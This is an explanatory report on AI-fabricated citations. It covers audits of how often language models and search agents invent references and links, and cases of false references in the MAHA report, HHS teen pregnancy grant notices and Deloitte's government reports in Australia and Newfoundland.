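Some of this work can no longer be repeated because the models it tested have been shut down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 7,067 papers that rely on at least one model its developer has since shut down, about a third of all papers using the major companies' closed models. Old error rates can still be useful, because an office may keep using an old or cheap model long after better ones appear.

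### The request and the subject

The wording of a request also changes the rate. Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works, and all ten models did worse when asked for recent works, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The failure rate was 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for foundational ones. Both figures are above the 41.7% for all references together, so they must describe a narrower set of prompts and can't be compared with the rates in the table.

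A likely reason is that other authors have had less time to cite a recent article, so its details appear less often in training text. It is therefore riskier for an official to ask a model without search for "the latest evidence" than for older research.

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. This is true in a narrow sense, because a model that gives no references cannot fabricate one. But the answers may still contain false statements, and they give the reader no source to check.

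Naser cites an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Mugaanyi and colleagues found rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. An average across subjects can therefore greatly understate the fabrication rate for a report on a neglected subject.

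Much ordinary chatbot use now involves search, but these audits mainly tested what models produce from memory. Naser selected models that could answer without retrieval, and Xu and colleagues describe the models as composing references rather than looking them up. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to a chatbot that searches before it answers.

### What counts as a false reference

The two audits also use different rules to decide whether a reference is real. Naser's program scores each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference that scores at least 80 counts as real. Xu and colleagues compare only the titles, character by character, and require a similarity above 0.9, which allows a difference of roughly one or two words in a long title. They ignore wrong authors and years because they want to find works that do not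 exist, not clerical errors.

The examples below apply both rules to a reference to a real article whose title has twelve different words. Naser's program measures title similarity by dividing the number of words the cited and real titles share by the number of different words across the two. If a model replaces two of the twelve words with new ones, the titles share 10 of 14 words, and the reference earns about 43 of the 60 points.

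| What the model gets wrong | Naser's score | Naser's rule | Xu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 80 | Real | Valid |
| The year and every author | 60 | Hallucinated | Valid |
| Two words of the title | 83 | Real | Probably invalid |

All three are corrupted references, since the article exists. Under each rule, some corrupted references can therefore count as fabricated, but not always the same ones.

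Naser tested the program by having GPT-4.1-mini recheck 75 references from each category using web search. All 75 that the program had confirmed were real, but so were eight of the 75 it had labelled hallucinated. Such mistakes make the published rates too high, although Naser calls the rates conservative. If 10.7% of all failed references were real, the overall rate would fall from 41.7% to about 37%. The 80-point threshold implies that the published rates also count references scoring 65 to 79 as false. If they do, the overall rate would fall further, because 71 of the 75 rechecked in that band were genuine.

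Xu and colleagues also applied their rule to references from real papers. Only 0.4% had a title similarity of 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references. Matching errors can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between these audits and Queen and Zou's result. The choice of models probably matters most, because models differed widely under identical conditions in Naser's audit.

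### References that reached publication

A model's fabrication rate does not show how many false references appear in papers, because authors find many references without AI and discard or correct some of what a model suggests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles.

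They narrowed the references down in four steps.

1. They looked up every title in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed unmatched entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. It then cleaned up badly extracted titles, and a second lookup reduced the figure to 1.54%.
3. They searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or several papers citing the same title.
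4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess.

The last step is necessary because some genuine references never match, for example when a database omits the work or software garbles the title. The rate of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues estimate how many unmatched references exceed the earlier rate, but they don't determine whether any particular one is a hallucination.

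| Source | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly numbers add up to 12,738. Dividing each by its rate gives a total of about 4.1 million references that month, so roughly 0.3% were hallucinated. For the whole of 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references, assuming the trends up to August continued. Dividing that estimate by the 111 million references would be wrong, because they span more than five years and cover only a tenth of the recent PubMed Central papers.

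AI is the most likely main cause of the excess of unmatched references after 2022. The excess was larger in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested more AI use, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields of arXiv, and the same relationship held for individual papers. Other factors may also have made references harder to match, such as the time newly published works can take to enter databases, and this evidence can't show how any one reference arose. The estimate also misses some errors, since a real title with invented authors still counts as a match.

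The false references are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. This pattern would be expected if many authors accept a few suggestions from a model without checking them. If models fabricate 20% of the references they supply, unchecked model suggestions would need to make up only about 1.5% of all references to produce a rate of 0.3% fabricated references in published papers.

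Hallucinated references that named identifiable researchers tended to name prominent ones, who had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A model composing a reference from likely words would produce the same bias, because prominent names appear more often in its training text.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which isn't designed to audit reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

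Xu and colleagues also audited published work, using a smaller collection of 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and computer security venues, published between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, about 0.03% of all the references. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

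The share of references that Xu and colleagues found invalid is about a tenth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for arXiv in August 2025. The two figures are compatible because Xu and colleagues averaged over six years and counted only references that a person had confirmed as invalid. In their survey of researchers, 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to a best case because it has good indexes and several layers of review. They also argue that less structured kinds of writing probably contain more hallucinations. This is plausible for government reports, which often cite web pages and unpublished documents, but it cannot be tested with data from scientific papers.

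### Invented links in answers that use search

Models that search the web still invent some of the links they cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave in answers to research queries. They tried to open each link, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

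Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues still consider their figures lower bounds, partly because they did not count links to sites that blocked their software.

Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Together, 10.7% of their links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But the 10.7% mostly reflects one agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the links.

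| System | Links per query | Dead links | Hallucinated links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

An average Gemini report therefore contained about 15 invented links, and an average OpenAI report one or two. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may have combined parts of the addresses of pages it had retrieved, while OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had visited, but they could not inspect either system to check. The comparison shows that a long list of sources is not evidence that a report is reliable.

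None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search were stale; the archive had never recorded any of them. This suggests that the models composed some addresses from memory even though search was available. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, as one would expect from a system that retrieves pages but uses a partly outdated index.

In a larger test of three newer models, 8.2% of 168,021 links were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. When the researchers gave models a link checker to use while answering, the share of dead links fell below 1%, though a working link only shows that a page exists.

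### Real sources that do not support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that also checks what the cited source contains. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

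The questions are deliberately difficult. Half of the questions about research come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. On easier tests, search had already raised scores close to the maximum. For example, GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. A single web page may state the answer to a SimpleQA question outright, while an answer about research has to describe methods, conditions and results that may be deep inside a long document.

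A software judge breaks each answer into separate claims and looks for the source cited for each one. It reads full web pages and PDFs where it can, because the short extracts in search results often omit the relevant passage. It then decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails on either point:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims extracted and checked

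Fan and colleagues give an example of an error that is harder to detect, because searching for the cited paper's title would not reveal it. A model cited the correct paper on SimpleQA but stated that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Fan and colleagues found that even with search, the strongest models still had problems citing sources that supported the content.

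The overall average combines a rate per response with a rate per claim. For programming questions, where models seldom cite sources, the judge assesses each response as a whole and looks for invented software packages and functions. In the other three subjects, the judge assesses individual claims but leaves out those without a citation, so the rate does not cover everything a model asserts.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content. If all its disagreements about content were in the same direction, the measured support rate would be about 12 points too high or too low. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content, so even careful readers sometimes differ over whether a source supports a claim.

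Even so, at a rate near 30%, an answer with about twelve claims, the typical length of the ten answers in that check, would have three or four hallucinated claims on average. Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may do better, but the low fabrication rates that Queen and Zou report would not show this, because their test covers only whether a cited work exists.

Models also hallucinated more often later in a conversation, as they built on their own earlier mistakes. A user who keeps asking for more detail may therefore get less reliable answers that look just as well sourced. Models hallucinated less when they reasoned before answering, but more reasoning did not necessarily help further.

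The two postgraduates who tested the judge took about ten hours to check about 120 claims, roughly five minutes each, because they had to understand each paper before deciding what it supported.

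## Two US health documents with studies that do not exist

In May 2025, reporters at NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, spent five days checking the 522 references in a US government report on children's health, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. Several of the cited studies did not exist. In August 2026, a federal judge described a similar problem in two funding notices from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The evidence of AI use is stronger for the report, but the notices had more serious consequences.

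### The Make America Healthy Again report

The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released its report on 22 May 2025. The Trump administration had commissioned it to identify the root causes of chronic disease in children. Its 73 pages covered ultra-processed foods, chemicals, technology and mental health, and children's medicines and vaccines (Freedman, 2025, *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist*). Kennedy said the report used "gold-standard" science. The commission presented it as a foundation for new policy and planned to publish a strategy that August.

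In NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, reporters Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto counted seven references in the report to works that did not appear to exist. Dozens of other references had broken links, missing or wrong authors, or wrong issue numbers. The seven are 1.3% of the report's 522 references, but a language model's error rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has disclosed how many of the references came from one.

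The report cited one of the seven for its claim that about 20–25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15–20% had depressive symptoms, with higher rates among girls. The reference listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of an article in the December 2022 issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* and gave a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to an article's web page. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the code led to an error page and that the volume and issue numbers led to a different article by other people. The reference looked believable because Keyes does study mental health and substance use, but she told NOTUS that it was "not a real paper that I or my colleagues were involved with".

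Other references credited real specialists with nonexistent articles, as ChatGPT often did in the literature reviews of 2023. The MAHA report credited the psychiatric researcher Robert Findling with an article on drug advertising that his university confirmed he had not written. It also cited an article under the name of Harold Farber, a pediatric lung specialist, for the claim that doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild asthma cases. Farber denied writing the article or ever working with its other supposed authors. When NOTUS searched Google for the exact title, the only result was the MAHA report.

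NOTUS also found unsupported citations:

- The report cited a review of antidepressants as showing that therapy alone works as well as psychiatric medicine or better. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on the review, said it had compared the drugs only with one another and with a placebo.
- A study cited on screen time and children's sleep had tested college students. The reference also named the wrong journal, according to Mariana Figueiro, one of the researchers.
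- The report stated that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009. The cited paper found an eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005.

Published counts of the false references differ. NOTUS reported seven nonexistent works, while Tuquero described the seven as four nonexistent articles and three misdescribed ones. Tuquero may have counted the examples that NOTUS discussed in detail, which were four missing articles and three misdescribed studies. NOTUS's figure is probably better, because NOTUS did the original checking and later reported that the administration had removed seven nonexistent references.

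### The "oaicite" markers

The Washington Post found the text "oaicite" in some of the report's links. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that dozens of footnotes had the marker. It probably stands for "OpenAI" and "cite". ChatGPT uses such markers as placeholders for sources, and its interface normally turns them into clickable links. This sometimes fails, and users have reported seeing the raw text in answers. Someone who copies an answer into a document may copy the marker too.

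The markers are strong evidence that some of the report's citations came from ChatGPT, but they do not show who used it or whether it wrote any of the report's text. An official could have written a passage unaided and then asked ChatGPT for supporting studies, or ChatGPT could have drafted both the passage and its references. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models often invent references when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

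The markers do not identify the false references either. If dozens of footnotes had markers and only seven of the cited works did not exist, most of the marked footnotes must have cited real works.

### The White House's explanation and the corrections

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not "negate the substance of the report". When reporters asked whether AI had helped produce the report, she referred them to HHS, which did not reply to PolitiFact. HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard told NOTUS that the department had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the report's substance was unchanged.

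Formatting errors could explain a broken link or a misplaced issue number, but not a citation to an article that no journal published and whose supposed author denies writing it.

By 30 May, the day after NOTUS published its findings, the administration had replaced the report on its website. Tuquero compared the two versions.

| Statement in the first version | False reference | Corrected version |
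|---|---|---|
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Article credited to Keyes | Cites a 2024 report by KFF, a health policy organisation, which gives 21% and 17% |
| Advertising for antidepressants led parents to make inappropriate requests for them | Two articles on drug advertising, one credited to Findling | States that advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs, and cites a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
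| Doctors overprescribe in an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases | Article credited to Farber | States that there is evidence of overprescription, without a figure |

The corrections affected the claims differently. The original figures for anxiety and depression were about right, since the new source's figures fall within the original ranges. The asthma figure was removed. Farber had told NOTUS that even his real research could not support it, because he had studied one Medicaid programme in Texas with data from 2011 to 2015. The claim about advertising became more cautious, and its new source was almost 20 years old.

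The report's overall conclusions did not change. The administration kept the general point of each passage and changed the source or the wording, which is reasonable if the point has other support. But readers of the first version could not tell which statements were based on evidence. NOTUS later reported that the updated version contained new errors.

### What the law required for teen pregnancy grants

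Congress has funded local programmes through the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010, with $101 million for 2026. Up to a tenth of the money can go to training, evaluation and other support. According to Judge Christopher Cooper's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), the law reserves three-quarters of the rest (Tier 1) for replicating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The remaining quarter (Tier 2) is for developing and testing new approaches.

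On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications, one for each tier. Both required programmes to include "sexual risk avoidance", which both sides in the later lawsuit agreed meant an abstinence-only approach. They also required "body literacy", the department's term for understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS began ending existing grants whose content did not fit its priorities. It cancelled 53 of 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

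Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two nonprofits sued in July. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a federal agency's decisions must be "reasonable and reasonably explained". A court can block a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence before it or the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

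HHS therefore had to give a reasonable explanation for making every grantee teach body literacy. Tier 1 also required a proven programme to replicate. HHS acknowledged in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and one of the nonprofits said in evidence that it knew of no curriculum that centred on the subject as HHS described it. Even if all the references had been genuine, they would not have met the Tier 1 requirement unless one of them evaluated such a programme.

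### The seven articles in the notices

The two notices cited seven articles on body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, tried to find them and reported in a sworn declaration that five did not exist as cited. Two of these appeared to be "completely made up". The other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals, so they may be corrupted references to those articles.

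Some of the real articles HHS cited also failed to support its claims, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). HHS cited one for a point about adolescents' sexual decisions, but the article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, but HHS cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Crosscheck is a little-known website, and its article attributes one appeals court's words to another, so these details are less certain than those in the court's opinion.

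Cooper wrote that studies cited in the notices "appear either not to exist" or not to back up the claims attached to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", a phrase Etzioni had used about the MAHA report. Crosscheck reported that the judge "found" that the citations did not exist, but Cooper wrote "appear" and warned that conclusions reached this early in a case could change.

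He also did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. He observed that the errors looked like those AI produces, which is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for AI use. The opinion mentions no software markers, drafts or admission. AI is a likely explanation for the two apparently invented articles and the three others with titles resembling those of real articles in other journals, but these errors do not prove that it was used.

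### The department's reply

The plaintiffs filed Talmor's declaration with their request for an injunction on 15 July. HHS's lawyers replied nine days later in *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They argued that the law left funding choices to the department, that the notices were not yet final decisions, and that Congress had neither required nor prohibited the abstinence component. The part defending the policy's merits does not mention the disputed references.

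The lawyers did argue that the notices gave "extended explanations" of the department's priorities and goals, and pointed to pages 5 to 12 as an example. The references Talmor checked are on pages 6 to 8. The lawyers also wrote that a full review would show HHS had "considered the available evidence", but that a complete discussion was not possible in such an urgent case.

At the hearing, a government lawyer said that not every programme had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper wrote in the opinion that this might be sensible, but it was the lawyer's position and not what was written in the notices. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) notes that HHS did not respond when the Washington Post asked about the ruling.

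### What the ruling did to the policy

On 19 August 2026 Cooper granted a preliminary injunction barring HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling in the lawsuit (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The order did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether Cooper's court or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, had power over them. HHS could still invite applications under its earlier rules.

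The grant holders therefore won the chance to compete for future money, but they did not get their old grants back. King County had told the court that it would run out of money for a study within two months, which would waste most of three years' work. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff.

The plaintiffs then asked the court, on 2 September, to hold the unspent money, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. Most of it was still unspent later that month, with days left in the financial year, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). In October Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the government had illegally awarded programme funds, with unusual haste and out of public view. *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the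 recipient as a contractor linked to Trump.

Cooper discussed the false references in one passage of a 61-page opinion that gave several other reasons for thinking the policy unlawful. HHS had not defined terms such as "normalizing" sexual activity, had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence programmes everywhere, and had not explained why it was abandoning its previous approach. In October 2025 another judge, Beryl Howell, had struck down an earlier version of some of the same rules as vague and unexplained. Cooper's account of that decision mentions no false references. He would probably have blocked the new policy even if all seven articles had been genuine, although the invented ones made it harder for HHS to argue that it had considered the evidence.

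False references in the MAHA report led to a website correction, while those in the funding notices contributed to an injunction, largely because the documents had different legal status. The MAHA report made claims about children's health but set no conditions for receiving public money. The funding notices did set conditions, so organisations that stood to lose grants could challenge the department's reasons in court, and their lawyers had a strong motive to look up every reference.

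A court reviewing an agency's decision can consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made that decision. Replacing the references after publication, as the administration did with the MAHA report, would therefore not have helped HHS defend the notices.

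## Deloitte's reports for Australia and for Newfoundland and Labrador

In 2025 academics and journalists found nonexistent references in reports that the consulting firm Deloitte had sold to two governments. Deloitte admitted in both cases that its staff had used AI on the references. The US health department made no such admission about its documents. Australian officials later released letters and emails showing what Deloitte and the government each checked before publication.

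### A review of automated welfare penalties

Australians on unemployment benefits must meet "mutual obligations", such as looking for work. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system suspends people's payments when it records that they haven't met these obligations. It issued nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system worked as intended, partly by comparing its code with the law.

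Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report in July, for about A$440,000. Deloitte found undetected defects, poor documentation and a punitive approach that worsened the effects of system errors.

Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, credit Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, with exposing the errors. On 22 August their newspaper, the Australian Financial Review, asked Deloitte and the department about four sources:

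- Two were books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Rudge's university. Crawford confirmed that neither existed.
- One was an article on social security by Carolyn Adams, which did not appear to exist either.
- One was an article by Terry Carney, which existed under a different title. Deloitte had cited it in support of modular software design, but the newspaper pointed out that it argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

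Five days later the newspaper raised a more serious problem. The Final Report, which examined whether the system followed the law, discussed a court case brought by Deanna Amato over "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as stating in paragraphs 25 and 26 that "The burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence". The judge's name was Davies, and her orders contained neither that sentence nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte also gave the case a number that belonged to an unrelated migration case.

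### How many references were wrong

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) checked Deloitte's citations line by line after the newspaper's questions, and released emails containing the check under freedom-of-information law. The list for the Final Report has 140 entries. The department marked 46 of them (33%) for review. For 23 entries (16%), it could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist.

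Those 23 entries cover only 16 sources, because one of the invented Crawford books appears six times and the wrongly titled Carney article three times. Most of the other 23 entries had smaller faults, such as a misspelt name, a missing co-author or an outdated version. Published counts of the errors vary partly for this reason. Tadros and Karp mention three nonexistent academic references, but also a dozen deleted citations of Crawford's two supposed books.

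The figure of 23 is approximate because the department's own check contained mistakes. Its staff flagged the wrong number in three citations of an ombudsman's report but accepted the same wrong number in two others. They also accepted every citation of another article by Carney, although Deloitte's two documents placed it in different journals. The check concentrated on whether sources existed and had the right details, so it would have missed most citations of sources that didn't support the claims.

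### What Deloitte admitted about AI

Deloitte's explanation changed over eight weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Deloitte's account |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Employment department | The errors affected only footnotes and the reference list. AI is not mentioned. |
| 2 September | Finance department | Generative AI tools had produced errors in citations, and a further review had found more. |
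| 26 September | Employment department | The summary of the Amato case also contained errors. |
| 14 October | Employment department | Staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". |

The letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, gives the fullest account of how Deloitte used AI. With the employment department's consent, Deloitte used a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's computer service to help analyse the system's code. Later, while preparing the documents for publication, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's internal chatbot, to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case. They also gave the software draft citations and a source list to "complete and format".

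A model asked to complete a citation is more likely to fabricate details if the draft gives only an author and a subject. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 had fabricated more than half of its references in the 2023 literature reviews. If Deloitte's account is right, the model added the invented quotation while shortening the case summary. Without the prompts and earlier drafts, outsiders can't rule out that some errors were in the text before the model was used.

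Two footnotes in the Final Report give another reason for doubt. Their web addresses end with a website's name, a plus sign and a number, stray text that ChatGPT's source labels can leave behind when a user copies an answer. Reformatting a finished list would not normally add this text, which suggests that somebody had also used ChatGPT to look for sources. The text does not show that ChatGPT supplied the false ones. The department flagged one of the two footnotes for a broken link and accepted the other.

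Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter of 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement in writing.

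The revised Final Report left some confusion because its new disclosure describes the approved tool for analysing code but not the chatbots that Deloitte blamed for the citations. When the revision appeared, Rudge called the disclosure a "confession" and argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The letters, which became public later, support the narrower conclusion that AI helped with the code analysis, with the client's knowledge, and that the known errors came from work on the text at the end.

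### The refund

In her letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. The finance department told a Senate hearing on 8 October that the refund was A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens, whose senator had asked the question. This is about 22% of the contract price.

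Some accounts greatly overstate the refund by giving the contract price instead. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, for example, reports a partial refund of US$290,000. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives the contract price as A$439,000, or US$289,000. At that exchange rate, the refund was worth about US$64,000.

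The errors may cost Deloitte more in the long run. In December 2025 the finance department was reviewing the firm's place on a list of approved government suppliers and asking other departments whether they had concerns about its work.

### The corrections and the findings

The department published the revised documents on 3 October. Deloitte had corrected citations, rewritten the summary of the Amato case and edited the text for clarity. It said none of the changes affected the findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. In February 2026 the department replaced the Final Report again to make further corrections (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

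Deloitte's claim is plausible for the technical findings, because these came from the system's code, internal documents and interviews, and a wrong book title does not change that evidence. It is less convincing for the passages on law and administration, which cited the false sources as support.

On 22 August, Deloitte offered its first set of replacements, with a "corrected reference" for each disputed source. It replaced Adams's supposed article on lessons from the social security system with one she had written about the office of Australia's information commissioner. The new article was on a different subject, so it did not restore the original evidence. Either the passage had never had a source, or Deloitte had lost track of it.

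### The health workforce plan

The second report, Newfoundland and Labrador's Health Human Resources Plan, came from Deloitte's Canadian business, which is legally separate from the Australian firm. Released on 29 May 2025, the plan projects staffing in 21 occupations over ten years and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). The province paid just under C$1.6 million for the 526-page report, in eight instalments, according to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025).

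On 22 November The Independent, a news site in the province, reported that at least four of the cited articles did not exist or did not appear to. It asked some of the supposed authors about them:

- The plan cited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues for the claim that retention incentives save money because keeping staff costs less than recruiting and training replacements. MacLeod called the citation false. Her team had studied rural nursing, but "we never did do a cost-effectiveness analysis", and it had never had the financial data for one.
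- The plan cited Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher at Dalhousie University, and six others for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective. She replied that the article "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six.

Another citation named an article in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* on the workload and stress of respiratory therapists during the pandemic. Its link led to an article on another subject. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that the journal had never published the cited article.

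Deloitte replied four days after the story appeared. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes an unnamed spokesperson who denied that anyone had used AI to write the report but admitted that staff "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". The firm accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and promised to correct them. It stood by its recommendations and did not answer questions about a refund. The health department required Deloitte to review every citation and report back, according to VOCM, a local radio station.

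If staff used AI to "support" citations, they may have written a claim first and then asked for a study to back it up. The claim may then never have had a source, which makes the false reference more serious than a clerical error. The statement about therapists' stress is probably true anyway. The claims about the cost of recruitment are a bigger problem, because a government might base spending on them and MacLeod's team never did the calculation attributed to it.

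The health department now defends the report on different grounds. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the report's long-term value lies in a model for forecasting staff needs, and that the false citations did not affect this model. That may well be true, but it does not answer the question about the recommendations on recruitment and incentives.

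### The Education Accord

The province had already had a similar scandal in September 2025, when the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported false citations in the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for its schools. A team from Memorial University had led the work, which cost more than C$755,000, according to The Independent.

In this case the client may have introduced the errors. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who wrote the plan, said the false references were probably added inside the government after they submitted their draft. On 29 November the education department called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable and promised strict review of any use of AI "within government". Brake (2026), in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, says this appears to support their account. The statement comes close to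 an admission, but the department did not say who had used AI or when. Comparing the submitted draft with the published version would show whether the false references were added after submission.

### Who was responsible for checking

In Australia, the contractor, Deloitte, clearly had the main duty. Rishniw wrote that the final payment depended on a report meeting "professional quality standards", and she used this condition to reclaim the money. Deloitte had also trained its staff to check AI output against the original sources, and it acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. It told the finance department that staff had reviewed the chatbots' output and missed some errors. The firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, later apologised and admitted that staff had not followed the proper review process (Deloitte (2025)).

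Other terms protected the department less than they might seem to. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte said it believed its statements were accurate but gave no warranty. According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), standard federal contracts also require suppliers to report "significant events", including matters that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte argued that the errors did not qualify. A duty to report problems also helps only once the supplier has noticed them, and the finance department learned of these errors from the media.

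The employment department had a chance to find the errors before it published the report. On 1 July, three days before delivery, one of its officials sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including broken links in 11 footnotes, so someone had tested the links. This exposed typing errors in genuine references but missed the invented books, because none of the 23 entries that the department later failed to find had a link.

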